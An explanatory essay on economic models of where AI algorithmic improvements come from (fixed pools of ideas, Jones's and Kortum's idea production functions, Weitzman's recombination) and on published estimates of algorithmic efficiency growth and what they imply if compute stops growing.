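# Fixed pool or growing combinations: models of where AI algorithms come from, and what they predict if compute stops growing

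## Algorithms, compute and the production of ideas

Modern AI systems are neural networks, programs whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. Developers set these numbers by training the network on a large body of data, processed in batches. After each batch, the computer adjusts the parameters slightly to improve the network's predictions. Compute is the amount of calculation this takes, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single addition or multiplication. Training a language model, which learns to predict text, takes roughly six FLOP per parameter for each token (word fragment) in the training data. A model with 10 billion parameters trained on 200 billion tokens therefore needs about 1.2 × 10²² FLOP.

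AI has improved partly because developers used more compute and partly because researchers found better algorithms, which get more out of each operation. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* adds data as a third cause. It estimates that the training compute of the largest models grows about 5x a year and algorithmic efficiency grows 2–6x a year.

Increasing compute takes chips, electricity and money. Better algorithms depend on ideas, and accounts of where ideas come from differ. Ideas may come from a fixed pool that research slowly uses up. They may be combinations of earlier ideas, so that every discovery adds ingredients for others. Or each step may make possible further steps that were impossible before. A separate claim, which could hold under any of these accounts, is that researchers can find or use many ideas only once they have enough compute. What would happen to AI progress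 if compute stopped growing depends a good deal on which of these claims are right.

### Training, experiments and inference

AI laboratories use a small part of their compute for final training runs, which produce the models they release. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that these runs took about 10% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024. The rest went to experiments, in which researchers try out ideas in runs that never become a product. Estimates for Chinese companies are similar.

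Inference compute is the compute used to run a model after training. Chatbots use it to answer questions, and AI laboratories also use it to run agents that write code and carry out experiments in-house. There are no public data on how much of their research budget the laboratories spend on this, but OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to internal coding inference had grown 100-fold in six months.

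All three uses draw on the same kind of chips. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) splits the growth in compute into two factors: compute per dollar, which grows about 1.5x a year, and investment, which grows about 2.5x a year. Together these have let the largest training runs grow about 4x a year for a decade.

People often write "compute" without saying which kind they mean, but models differ in which kind they include. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, models only inference compute, as a stock of automated researchers, and warns that the model leaves out experiment compute. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, make experiment compute the only input to better algorithms. The effect of a compute freeze depends on what is frozen. A cap on the largest training run would have left about nine tenths of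 OpenAI's 2024 research compute untouched. If the total stock were frozen, any extra inference compute for AI agents would have to come from experiments, training or serving customers.

### Measuring a better algorithm

Algorithmic progress is the fall over time in the training compute needed to reach a given level of capability, whether through better methods or better data. The compute-equivalent gain measures this for a single innovation, as how many times more compute the old method needs to match the new one. A method that reaches the same score with a third of the compute has a gain of 3.

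Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, estimated a 7.2-fold gain (95% interval 3.3 to 45.7) from the transformer, the 2017 network design that became dominant in language modelling. The size of such a gain depends on the test and the older method used for comparison. On English-to-French translation, Hernandez and Brown had earlier found that a transformer needed 61 times less compute than a 2014 design.

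Nobody can add up the gains from every innovation in the field, not least because companies keep many of them secret. Researchers mostly infer progress from what compute fails to explain. Let T be training compute and A algorithmic efficiency. Let C be capability, on a scale that would rise in step with training compute if methods never changed. Then

C = A × T, and so A = C / T.

Suppose a developer trains this year's best model with 4 times the compute used for last year's, and last year's methods would have needed 12 times the compute to match it. Then algorithmic efficiency (A) has tripled. The product of A and training compute (T) is called effective compute. Economists measure technology in much the same way, as the part of economic growth that capital and labour leave unexplained (the Solow residual). Both measures have the same weakness, which is that they include the effects of anything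 the analyst failed to measure.

Whitfill and colleagues estimated algorithmic progress from growth in the time horizon, a measure of capability that the evaluation group METR defines as the length of task, in human working time, that an AI agent completes with a 50% success rate. To isolate the effect of compute, they compared models within two families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, whose members share their methods and differ in compute. Within those families, 1% more compute went with a horizon about 0.45% longer. They then divided the historical growth rate of the horizon by 0.45 to get the growth rate of effective compute, and subtracted the growth rate of actual training compute. This left algorithmic progress of about 3.5x a year, with a 95% interval from roughly 2x to 37x. They urge caution about the 0.45 slope, which rests on two families.

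The formula C = A × T assumes that A is the same at every scale. Anson Ho, in *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), an essay for the research institute Epoch AI, explains this with a graph of capability against the logarithm of training compute. A better algorithm shifts the line to the left, and the formula requires the new line to run parallel to the old one. If the new line is steeper, the same method might have a gain of 3 at small scale and 30 at large scale, and a laboratory that only scaled up would seem to be making algorithmic progress without having had any new ideas. The assumption looks doubtful, since Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, found much smaller gains at small scale than at the frontier.

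A also varies across the industry. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) compared 809 language models in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* and found that some developers of smaller models were up to 61 times more compute-efficient than others. Even within one company, models at the 90th percentile of efficiency got 41 times more out of their compute than models at the 10th. Ho, a co-author of the 2024 estimate, concedes that he and his colleagues treated all laboratories as equally good at any given date. One critic estimates that this assumption could have made progress look up to nine times faster than it was.

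Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues could not separate the effect of better algorithms from that of better training text, and Ho now suspects that data account for most of the measured gains. Part of that contribution may come from not counting the compute used to produce the data. In distillation, for example, a developer trains a small model on the outputs of a large one, called the teacher. DistilBERT, an early case, kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities with about 3% of the training compute, but that figure excludes the compute used to train the teacher.

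### The published rates

The best-known estimate of algorithmic progress, now a historical one, comes from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues. They fitted a statistical model to 231 language models from 2012 to 2023 and found that the compute needed to predict text with a given accuracy halved every 8.4 months, an efficiency gain of about 3x a year. The estimate covers only pretraining, the long first stage in which a network learns to predict text. It leaves out post-training, the later stages that turn the network into an assistant or teach it to reason at length, which have produced much of the recent improvement.

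Later estimates include at least some post-training, and most are higher. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) combined 38 tests into one capability score and estimated progress at about 6x a year. They assumed equal progress at all scales because they lacked the data to do otherwise. In MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, Scher (2025)guessed 20x a year overall. Scher's number is for catch-up, the yearly fall in the compute needed to match a level that an earlier model has already reached. Distillation helps a great deal with catching up but much less with surpassing the best existing model.

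Ho's own best guess in February 2026 was that training efficiency, including gains from post-training, grew about 10x a year. Ho said the guess might be different on another day and gave a reason to doubt it. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 appeared almost six years apart, so at 10x a year DeepSeek-V3 should be about a million times more efficient, but the two designs do not look that different.

The newest figures are lower, though Cunningham and colleagues still used 3x in their own calculations in September 2026. They also note that training a model to match GPT-2, which dates from 2019, has become 700 times cheaper in seven years, or about 2.5x a year. In October Tadepalli pooled four estimates and also got about 2.5x. The main one came from *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025), which measured a different quantity, the fall in the inference compute needed to reach a fixed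 test score.

| Source | Rate per year | Range | What it measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues | about 3x | 1.8x–6.3x | Pretraining compute for a fixed accuracy at predicting text, 2012–2023 |
| Whitfill and colleagues | 3.5x | 2x–37x | Training compute behind METR's time horizon |
| Mertens and colleagues | about 3.4x (7.5x over some 20 months) | – | Progress common to all developers, early 2023 to late 2024 |
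| Ho, Denain and colleagues | 6x | 1x–50x | Training compute for a fixed score across 38 tests |
| MIRI (Scher) | 20x | 2x–200x | Training compute to catch up with an existing level |
| Epoch AI (Ho) | 10x | 2x–50x | All training; a judgement |
| *The Price of Progress* | about 3x | 1.5x–6.8x | Inference compute for a fixed score |
| Tadepalli | 2.5x | 1.5x–7.5x | Pool of inference and training estimates |

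The ranges overlap so heavily that the central figures hardly contradict one another, although some are 95% intervals, some are 80% intervals, and one is a spread across model families. The evidence supports no estimate much more precise than "several times a year". For pretraining alone, 3x a year is a reasonable working number. The 10x for all training may be right, but it rests on one informed guess. It also differs from the 10x a year in *From AGI to ASI*, which is the growth of effective compute from hardware, spending and algorithms together.

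Compute and algorithms improved together, which makes it harder to tell from the record what would happen if compute stopped growing. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues estimate that between 2014 and 2023 algorithms improved performance as much as 22,000 times more compute would have, while actual compute grew about a million-fold. Mertens and colleagues attribute 80–90% of performance at the frontier to compute. Ho notes a partial exception, a year up to early 2026 in which capabilities improved with little growth in training compute. But the total stock of AI chips has been growing about 3.3x a year, so that year was at most a pause in the size of training runs, not in the compute available for experiments.

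### From a growth rate to an account of ideas

These rates affect takeoff speed, which is how quickly AI goes from automating AI research to far exceeding human ability. At 3x a year, a thousandfold gain in algorithmic efficiency takes a little over six years. At 10x it takes three, and it could take much less if automated research raises the rate. Cunningham and colleagues define self-sustaining acceleration as progress that speeds up through its own feedback while compute, human labour and other outside inputs stay constant. They reserve "intelligence explosion" for capabilities that go to infinity in finite time, whereas Tadepalli defines a "software-driven intelligence explosion" as a self-sustaining acceleration with fixed compute and human labour. A takeoff could be fast without self-sustaining acceleration if enough new compute kept arriving from outside.

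Past rates are a poor guide to a world in which compute has stopped growing or AI systems do the research. Predicting progress in that world requires a model of how ideas are produced. Cunningham and colleagues use the idea production function, a standard tool in economics that they take from Charles Jones's 1995 work on economic growth. Its inputs are effort and existing knowledge, and its output is new knowledge. In AI, the new knowledge is a rise in A. The effort consists of people's working hours, the compute for their experiments and, increasingly, the labour of AI systems running on inference compute.

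No one disputes that more effort brings more ideas. The effect of existing knowledge is harder to determine, because it could make new ideas either harder or easier to find. Researchers can remove duplicated text from their training data only once, and Tadepalli counts that among the easy gains already made. But some refinements that followed the transformer, such as more efficient ways to compute attention (its core operation), would have made little sense before the transformer existed.

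Compute complicates this further because it can count as research effort, through experiments, and can also determine whether an idea is useful once someone has it. In the model of Whitfill and colleagues, halving the growth of compute halves the growth of the time horizon. In Tadepalli's model, progress may accelerate even though compute stays fixed. Both models start from Jones's function but use different inputs. The question is therefore both whether existing knowledge makes the next idea harder or easier to find and how compute affects the answer.

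## The fixed pool: why ideas may get harder to find

In the fixed-pool model, all possible discoveries exist in advance, and research gradually uses them up. Researchers find the easiest ideas first, so later ones take more effort. If the pool is finite, progress must eventually stop. If the pool is endless but each further percentage gain takes more effort than the last, progress can continue for as long as effort keeps growing.

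### A pool that runs out

Suppose that all the improvements possible in some area would together make training 1,000 times more efficient, and that each unit of research effort finds half of what is left. Improvements multiply, so the halving applies to the logarithm of the gain. The first unit of effort then brings a gain of about 32x, the second 5.6x and the third 2.4x. The tenth brings less than 1%. In general,

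remaining gain = G × exp(−r × effort),

where G is the logarithm of the total gain available at the start, effort is all the research done so far, and r is the rate at which effort searches the pool (about 0.69 in the example). Doubling the number of researchers empties the pool twice as fast and adds nothing to it.

Parts of AI research work like this. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of kernels, the low-level routines that carry out a network's arithmetic on a chip. If today's kernels are 50% efficient, better ones can at most double the speed. They also cite an "apple-picking" model in which AI agents soon exhaust the easy optimisations.

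AI software as a whole must have a limit too, because a fixed set of chips can only do so much. Nobody knows how far away that limit is. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) gives two reasons to think that AI able to automate its own research would still be well short of it. First, humans were the first animals on Earth intelligent enough to do science, and are unlikely to be the most intelligent possible. Second, such an AI would probably need orders of magnitude more computation to train than a human brain performs while growing up, which suggests that much more efficient learning is possible. The second argument is more specific, but it compares very different kinds of hardware, and an algorithm that suits neurons may not suit chips.

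### An endless pool with rising costs

The other version comes from the economics of growth. In models from around 1990, such as Paul Romer's, a constant number of researchers kept technology growing at a constant rate, and more researchers made it grow faster. In reality, research employment rose dramatically in the United States, France, Germany and Japan without any matching rise in productivity growth. Jones (1995), in *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth*, therefore modified Romer's model so that steady growth would require growing effort. Applied to AI, and leaving out a constant that only sets the units, his equation is

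dA/dt = R^λ × A^(1−β).

A is algorithmic efficiency, dA/dt is the speed at which it rises, and R is research effort, with all inputs combined into one number. The exponent λ (lambda) measures how much the speed of progress increases when more effort goes in at the same time. If λ is 1, doubling the effort doubles the speed. If λ is 0.5, doubling the speed takes four times the effort. Jones (2004), in *Growth and Ideas*, suggests that λ is below 1 because researchers duplicate one another's work. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, cite a meta-analysis that also found fairly strong diminishing returns of this sort.

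The exponent β (beta) describes the effect of existing knowledge. It is easiest to understand after dividing both sides by A, which gives the growth rate:

(dA/dt) / A = R^λ / A^β.

Imagine that A has risen 100-fold while effort has stayed the same. The table compares progress then with progress at the start.

| β | Speed of progress (dA/dt) | Growth rate | Effect of existing knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
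| 2 | 100 times lower | 10,000 times lower | Hinders discovery outright |
| 1 | Unchanged | 100 times lower | None |
| 0.5 | 10 times higher | 10 times lower | Helps, but less than proportionally |
| 0 | 100 times higher | Unchanged | Sustains exponential growth at constant effort |

Romer assumed a β of 0. If β were negative, growth would accelerate even at constant effort.

When economists say that ideas are getting harder to find, they mean that β is above 0. This includes cases like the third row of the table, where earlier discoveries make researchers more productive, but not by enough to sustain the same percentage gains. The value of β also depends on the units of A. For example, the same progress in a chess program would give one β if measured in rating points and another if measured as a multiple of an older program's efficiency.

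Jones treats this exponent (he writes φ for 1 − β) as the balance of two opposing effects. Past discoveries help researchers, but the most obvious ideas have already been found. He compares the second effect to a pond stocked with 100 fish, where each catch makes the next one harder. The comparison fits a finite pool better than it fits his equation, in which A has no upper limit whatever the value of β. Because β reflects both effects, measuring it cannot establish that ideas come from a fixed pool. Earlier ideas could be opening up many new ones while something else, such as the growing difficulty of testing ideas, raises β.

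### The return to research

λ and β are hard to measure separately, but two growth rates are enough to find their ratio. Suppose that A grows at a constant rate. Then R^λ / A^β must be constant, so its top and bottom must grow equally fast. If g_R is the growth rate of effort and g_A the growth rate of efficiency, this means that λ × g_R = β × g_A, or

λ/β = g_A / g_R.

This ratio is the return to research, the number of times efficiency doubles for each doubling of effort. At a return of 2, doubling the effort eventually quadruples efficiency. At a return of 0.5, doubling efficiency takes four times the effort. A return of 1 is an important threshold if AI systems take over the research, because each gain in efficiency then adds to the research effort.

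The ratio alone does not determine how quickly progress would slow if effort stopped growing. In a field with a return of 1 where efficiency has been tripling every year, the next ten years at constant effort would raise efficiency about 12-fold if λ and β are both 1, and about 42-fold if both are 0.5. Progress continues in both cases, but far more slowly than at the old pace, which would have raised efficiency 59,000-fold.

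### Only a new record counts

Jones's equation describes a slowdown but doesn't explain it. *Research, Patenting, and Technological Change* (Kortum, 1997) offers an explanation. Kortum wanted to know why US research employment had grown sixfold in four decades while patenting and productivity growth had stayed roughly constant. An earlier version, *A Model of Research, Patenting, and Productivity Growth* (1994), sets out the mechanism. In the model, researchers have ideas at random times. Each idea is a way of making some product, and its quality is a random draw from a fixed probability distribution. An idea is worth patenting only if it is better than the best existing one for that product.

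Records of this kind become rarer because each of the first n draws is equally likely to be the best, so the chance that the latest draw is a record is 1/n. The tenth idea has a 10% chance and the thousandth a 0.1% chance. The first thousand ideas produce about 7.5 records on average, and the next 999,000 produce only about seven more. These figures hold for any continuous distribution. A steady flow of records therefore requires an exponentially growing number of ideas, and so an exponentially growing amount of research.

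How much each record improves on the last depends on the tail of the distribution, which describes how common extremely good ideas are. If quality has an upper limit, the improvements shrink towards zero, as in a finite pool. If the tail is exponential, each record beats the last by the same absolute amount on average, which is a shrinking percentage. Kortum needed a Pareto distribution, which has a fatter tail, to keep the percentage constant. In this distribution, the chance that an idea's quality exceeds q is q^(−k). An idea that beats the current best therefore has a 2^(−k) chance of being more than twice as good, however good the current best is.

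This leads back to Jones's equation. The best of N ideas from a Pareto distribution has a quality of roughly N^(1/k). If A is that quality and R is the number of ideas tried per year, then

dA/dt = (1/k) × R × A^(1−k),

which, apart from the constant, is Jones's equation with λ = 1 and β = k. The return to research is 1/k. If k is 1, doubling the number of ideas ever tried makes the best one about twice as good. If k is 3, it makes it about 26% better.

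The model shows that steady exponential progress is compatible with a pool that research never replenishes, but it is weaker evidence that the real pool is like that. Kortum derived the Pareto tail from the steady growth he wanted to explain, so that growth cannot confirm the tail. His patent data could also be explained by companies patenting a smaller share of their inventions than they used to. Kortum had concluded in an earlier study that this must be part of the explanation, although surveys of research managers did not support it. With parameters that matched the growth of research and productivity, the model also predicted more research spending than actually occurred, and when the parameters were chosen to match the spending, industrial research accounted for only 10–20% of productivity growth.

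For AI, the model's most important limitation is that a discovery never improves the distribution from which later researchers draw. Kortum left out such spillovers to keep the model simple, but said he did not consider them unimportant. He suggested a version in which successful research shifts the distribution, so the pool would no longer be fixed.

### Measurements across industries

Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones and two co-authors tested whether research was becoming less productive in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020). They estimated the number of researchers by dividing research spending by researchers' wages, then compared that number with the growth the research produced. Shkliarevsky's *Is Our Research Productivity in Decline?* (2022) reports their finding that sustaining Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, took 18 times as many researchers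 as in 1971. They also examined agriculture, medical research and new drugs. For the US economy as a whole, they found that research productivity halved every 13 years. If λ is 1, their figures for the whole economy imply a β of about 3.1 and a return to research of about 0.32.

Chip research had a high return even though each further percentage gain came to require far more research. Forethought cites estimates of the return to research of about 7 for computing hardware in general and about 5 for graphics chips between 2006 and 2022, but warns that both may be somewhat too high. Chips improved so much that even a small β had a large effect. If β is 0.2 and λ is 1, a million-fold improvement means that each further percentage gain takes about 16 times as much research.

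Alexey Guzey criticized the work of Bloom and his co-authors, arguing that a handful of industries cannot establish a general trend and that total factor productivity (the Solow residual) is a poor measure of innovation. He concluded that nobody really knows whether research productivity is falling. Bloom and his co-authors had already acknowledged that cases were difficult to choose. For example, they left out the price of artificial light because they could not count all the research on generators, fluorescent bulbs and LEDs that had lowered it.

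Erdil and colleagues reanalysed the data on the US economy and found that the number of researchers and the level of productivity rose almost in parallel between 1948 and 2014, with a correlation of 0.974. As a result, the 67 years of data are only about as informative as three independent observations for separating λ from β. Their fit gave a return of about 0.25, close to the original estimate, but could not rule out that λ was zero (p = 0.13), which would mean that the number of researchers had no effect on productivity.

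It would be odd if research had no effect on productivity, so this result reflects the data more than it reflects research. If the counts of researchers are even roughly right, research effort multiplied but growth did not speed up. That is hard to reconcile with Romer's β of 0 unless something else was holding growth back. The figure of 0.32 is much less certain.

### Estimates for software and AI

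The best software data come from Stockfish, an open-source chess program. Erdil and colleagues converted 255 measurements of its playing strength into equivalent savings in computation. They also had daily counts of the tests its developers ran on proposed changes. They estimated λ at 0.39 and β at 0.48, for a return of 0.83. They showed that the test counts had some effect on progress (p = 0.004), but could not show that the return was below 1.

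For Stockfish, the simple ratio of growth rates overestimates the return. Efficiency grew 55% a year and testing 23%, which gives a return of 2.4, almost three times the fitted value. The ratio is reliable when efficiency and effort both grow steadily, or when λ is large. In Stockfish, λ was small, and efficiency jumped in 2020 when the program began to evaluate positions with a neural network.

For four other fields, Erdil and colleagues had only one figure for progress over the whole period, and they measured effort by the number of people publishing on the subject. The table gives their results, with 90% intervals for these four fields and standard errors for the economy and chess.

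| Field | Measure of effort | Simple ratio | Fitted return |
|---|---|---|---|
| US economy, 1948–2014 | Research spending divided by wages | 0.27 | 0.25 (standard error 0.06, assuming λ > 0) |
| Chess (Stockfish), from 2013 | Tests run per day | 2.4 | 0.83 (standard error 0.15) |
| Computer vision, 2012–2022 | Authors | 1.45 | 1.44 (0.82–2.42) |
| Reinforcement learning (data efficiency), 2015–2019 | Authors | 1.66 | 1.58 (0.46–3.67) |
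| Logic (SAT) solvers, 1997–2018 | Authors | 4.17 | 3.54 (1.28–6.90) |
| Linear programming, 1998–2018 | Authors | 1.51 | 1.08 (0.25–3.10) |

The four estimates based on authors are weak evidence. Before seeing any data, Erdil and colleagues allowed the return to lie almost anywhere between 0.03 and 37.5, then narrowed the range using a single observation per field. For logic solvers, they inferred even that observation from a remark that algorithms had contributed at least as much as hardware, combined with the two-year doubling of Moore's law.

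Forethought raises these estimates to a return of about 1 to 4 for AI software. It argues that they omit gains from post-training, which might raise the return by up to 2x, and new capabilities that efficiency measures miss, which might plausibly raise it by another 2x. Both adjustments are judgements. Forethought then lowers its range to about 0.5 to 2 if hardware stays constant, because past researchers had ever more compute for experiments and could look for easy improvements at each new scale of training. With fixed hardware they would lose both advantages, although more efficient algorithms would still reduce the compute each experiment needs.

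The 2026 calibration by Cunningham and colleagues includes compute in research effort from the start. They calculate the growth of effort as the average growth of its inputs, weighted by spending. Staff at the leading laboratories grew 2–3x a year, and the total stock of AI chips, their proxy for experiment compute, grew about 3.3x. Both are close to tripling, so the unknown spending shares have little effect on the average. With algorithmic efficiency also tripling each year, the return is ln 3 / ln 3 = 1.

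That result depends on the growth rates used. The same calculation would give 2.1 if efficiency grew 10x a year, as Ho guessed for all training, and 0.8 at Tadepalli's 2.5x. The staff figures count all employees, not just researchers, and the calculation leaves out the compute that AI agents use for research, which was probably small until recently. It also relies on the simple ratio that failed for Stockfish. A return near 1 is a reasonable central estimate, but the evidence does not show whether the true value is above or below 1.

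### Which input kept progress steady?

A more serious difficulty is that the number of researchers, experiment compute and the size of training runs all grew together. If algorithmic efficiency tripled every year, the record would look much the same whether the cause was more researchers, more experiments, or larger training runs that kept making new methods worthwhile. A compute freeze would do little harm to progress driven by hiring, but it would slow progress driven by experiments and could nearly stop progress that depended on ever larger training runs.

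The data fit several explanations equally well, which economists call an identification problem. More years of the same trends would not help much, because inputs that all grow exponentially remain almost perfectly correlated. The choice of input also changes the estimated return. In computer vision, efficiency doubled every nine months, and the simple ratio of 1.45 implies that the number of authors grew about 1.9x a year. If experiment compute grew 4x a year and accounted for half of research effort, the return would fall from 1.45 to about 0.9.

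Rapid progress may attract effort as well as result from it, because companies hire researchers and buy chips when a field looks promising. To separate the two effects, Erdil and colleagues looked for something that had changed the amount of effort without otherwise affecting progress, but they found nothing suitable.

Whitfill and Wu tried to estimate how easily labour and compute can replace each other in AI research from changes in their relative prices, but Cunningham and colleagues describe the findings as inconclusive. They propose that laboratories give research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and experiment compute, which would be expensive. A cheaper option is to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, with twice the compute, and with both.

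## Recombination: how each idea adds ingredients for others

In Kortum's model, a discovery makes the next one harder and gives later researchers nothing to build with. Recombination models start from the observation that new ideas are often combinations of old ones. *Recipes and Economic Growth* (Jones 2022) gives the example of Gutenberg's printing press, which combined movable type, paper, ink, advances in metallurgy and the wine press. Printing could then become an ingredient in other ideas.

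Combinations multiply much faster than their ingredients, so these models have no shortage of possible ideas. The puzzle is why progress has not exploded.

### Weitzman's pairs

Weitzman (1998), in *Recombinant Growth*, compared research to an agricultural station that cross-pollinates plants to breed better ones. In his model, researchers pair up existing ideas and spend money to find out whether each pair works. The more they spend on a pair, the more likely it is to succeed, though each extra dollar adds less. Successful pairs join the stock of ideas, and researchers can combine them with everything else in the next period. Weitzman's example was Edison, who combined thousands of materials with the rest of his light bulb before finding a filament that worked. Once the bulb existed, it could become part of a desk lamp or a headlight.

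With M ideas there are M(M − 1)/2 possible pairs. Suppose that H of them are new in a given period and that researchers spend S on them in total. Tsur and Zemel (2006), in *Endogenous Recombinant Growth*, write the outcome in a form equivalent to

new ideas = H × π(S/H),

where π is the probability that a pair succeeds, given the spending on it. With no spending, the probability is zero.

The essay *Taking a stab at some psychohistory* illustrates the model with a stock of 100 ideas. Research money is plentiful at first, and 1% of all pairs work (rounding down).

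| Round | Ideas at the start | New pairs to test | New ideas | Growth in the round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 4,950 | 49 | 49% |
| 2 | 149 | 6,076 | 60 | 40% |
| 3 | 209 | 10,710 | 107 | 51% |
| 4 | 316 | 28,034 | 280 | 89% |
| 5 | 596 | 127,540 | 1,275 | 214% |
| 6 | 1,871 | 1,572,075 | 15,720 | 840% |
| 7 | 17,591 | 152,963,460 | 1,529,634 | 8,700% |

This looks like ordinary exponential growth for three rounds, but the growth rate soon starts to climb because doubling the number of ideas roughly quadruples the number of pairs.

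### Why the explosion ends

The essay assumes that testing a pair of ideas costs $1 million and compares this with the US economy of 2020, which produced $21 trillion a year, enough to test at most 21 million pairs. The first six rounds are affordable, and even the sixth takes less than 10% of national income. The seventh would need 153 million tests, so spending all national income on research would produce 210,000 new ideas in that round instead of 1.5 million.

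From then on, the number of possible pairs no longer matters. If national income stayed the same, every later round would also add 210,000 ideas, so the stock would grow by 92% in the eighth round, 48% in the ninth and about 5% in the 27th.

In Weitzman's model, researchers can also get more ideas by spreading their money over more pairs, but the gains soon shrink. Suppose they have $100 million and the probability of success is 1 − e^(−x), where x is the spending per pair in millions. They get 10 ideas from 10 pairs, 63 from 100, 95 from 1,000 and 99.5 from 10,000, and they can never get more than 100. Tsur and Zemel show that this limit holds generally. As pairs become abundant, the cost of finding an idea falls towards a fixed minimum, and the number of new ideas becomes proportional to research spending.

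Growth then depends on how fast spending can rise. Weitzman assumed that new ideas raise national income and that a constant share of income goes to research. Spending therefore rises with the stock of ideas, and both end up growing at a constant percentage rate. Tsur and Zemel let society choose the share and found that a constant share is optimal in the long run, but only for economies that start with enough capital and earn a high enough return on it. Other economies eventually stop doing research and stagnate. For economies that do grow, Weitzman argued that there are always more potential ideas than anyone can process, and that the ultimate limit on growth is the capacity to turn them into usable ones.

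Steady growth also requires that a given amount of spending on a pair keeps giving the same chance of success. Growth can stop if combinations become harder to get working as they grow more complicated, or go to infinity if they become easier. Weitzman worked out conditions for each case, but which case applies is an empirical question.

The model predicts the number of ideas, so applying it to AI requires an assumption about how ideas affect algorithmic efficiency. If efficiency is proportional to the number of ideas, a constant research budget raises it by the same absolute amount each period, which corresponds to a β of 1 in Jones's 1995 equation. If each idea instead makes training, say, 5% more efficient, the same budget produces steady exponential growth, a β of 0. Tsur and Zemel use the first assumption for labour productivity. Gains in AI often multiply, which supports the second,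 but only if later ideas bring percentage gains as large as earlier ones did.

### Jones's recipes

Jones found it disappointing that combinations play almost no part in Weitzman's growth rate, and they do play a part in his own model. There, an idea is a recipe that can include or leave out each of n ingredients, so there are 2^n possible recipes. As in Kortum's model, each recipe's quality is a random draw from a fixed distribution, and only the best recipe so far is in use. Compared with Kortum's model, the number of draws grows much faster and the distribution has a thinner tail, so extremely good recipes are much rarer.

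Since the chance of a new record after N draws is about 1/N, the best recipe so far lies roughly at the level that one draw in N exceeds. For an exponential distribution with a mean of 1, the chance that a draw exceeds q is e^(−q). Setting this equal to 1/N gives

best quality ≈ ln N.

(The average is about 0.6 higher, however large N is.) Ten ingredients make 1,024 recipes, and the best has a quality of about 6.9. Twenty make over a million, with a best of about 13.9, and forty make 1.1 trillion, with a best of about 27.7. Each doubling of the ingredients squares the number of recipes, which doubles its logarithm. The best recipe's quality is therefore proportional to the number of ingredients, and if the ingredients grow by 3% a year, so does that quality.

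With a thin tail and no combinations, growth would become very slow. If the number of draws doubled every decade, the best quality would rise by 0.69 per decade, which is a shrinking percentage of its current level.

The result depends on the tail of the distribution. The table gives Jones's results for several distributions, without constants, and adds the case in which researchers introduce the same number of ingredients every year.

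| Distribution of quality | Best of 2^n recipes | If ingredients grow by a steady percentage | If the same number arrive every year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pareto (fat tail) | 2^(n/k) | Explosive growth | Exponential growth |
| Lognormal | e^√n | Accelerating growth | Growth rate falls slowly |
| Exponential | n | Exponential growth | Equal absolute gains |
| Normal | √n | Exponential growth at half the rate | Shrinking absolute gains |
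| Gompertz (very thin tail) | ln n | Equal absolute gains | Rapidly shrinking gains |

Recombination alone therefore predicts almost nothing about the speed of progress. With a Pareto tail and k = 3, each new ingredient would make the best recipe 26% better, so a constant number of researchers could keep progress exponential, as in Romer's model. With a normal distribution, the same number of researchers would make smaller and smaller improvements.

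Jones's model also resembles a fixed pool more than its name suggests. The quality of every possible recipe is set in advance, and no discovery improves the distribution of quality. Earlier discoveries matter because the order in which ingredients arrive determines which recipes researchers can try. In an earlier version of the paper, Jones (2020) gave the example of the smartphone, whose recipe had to wait for telephones, radio and semiconductors. He also considered letting each discovery count as a new ingredient, as Weitzman did. The number of recipes could then grow even faster than 2^n, but he left this out because researchers' ability to evaluate recipes is the constraint on progress, as in Weitzman's model.

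### The same curve from two models

Many draws from a thin-tailed distribution can produce the same progress as a few draws from a fat-tailed one. The next table compares Jones's model, where idea quality is exponentially distributed, with Kortum's model, where it has a Pareto tail with k = 1. In Kortum's model, the best of N ideas then has a quality of about N. An improvement is an idea that beats every earlier one, and each row counts the improvements since the previous row.

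| Best quality | Ingredients | Recipes tried (thin tail) | Improvements (thin tail) | Ideas tried (fat tail) | Improvements (fat tail) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6.9 | 10 | 1,024 | – | 7 | – |
| 13.9 | 20 | 1.05 million | 7 | 14 | 0.7 |
| 27.7 | 40 | 1.1 trillion | 14 | 28 | 0.7 |
| 55.5 | 80 | 1.2 × 10²⁴ | 28 | 55 | 0.7 |

If each row took ten years, a graph of the best quality would look the same in both models. The agreement goes beyond this example. Suppose that the chance of exceeding a quality of q falls as e^(−q^b), which covers the exponential distribution (b = 1) and approximates the tail of the normal (b = 2). The best of 2^n recipes is then proportional to n^(1/b). If R now stands for research effort and new ingredients arrive in proportion to it, quality A follows

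dA/dt ∝ R × A^(1−b).

This is the equation from Kortum's model, with b in place of k. A smooth record of progress therefore cannot show whether researchers are combining old ideas or drawing from a fixed pool, and neither can a longer record of progress and effort. If b equals k, the two models also predict the same slowdown when research effort stops growing.

### Counting the improvements

The number and size of the improvements do differ. In the thin-tailed model, each improvement raises the best quality by 1 on average, which is a gain of about 14% when the best quality is 6.9 but 2% when it is 55. Each doubling of quality therefore takes more improvements than the last. In the fat-tailed model with a k of 1, half of all improvements more than double the quality, so it can keep doubling even if improvements arrive at a slow, steady rate.

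Jones tested this on patents. Kortum's model requires a constant flow of them, and US inventors received about 40,000 in each of the years 1915, 1950 and 1985. But in 2019 they received 186,000, and the US patent office granted 390,000 in total. According to Jones, if Kortum's model were right, this increase would have made economic growth accelerate eightfold, which didn't happen.

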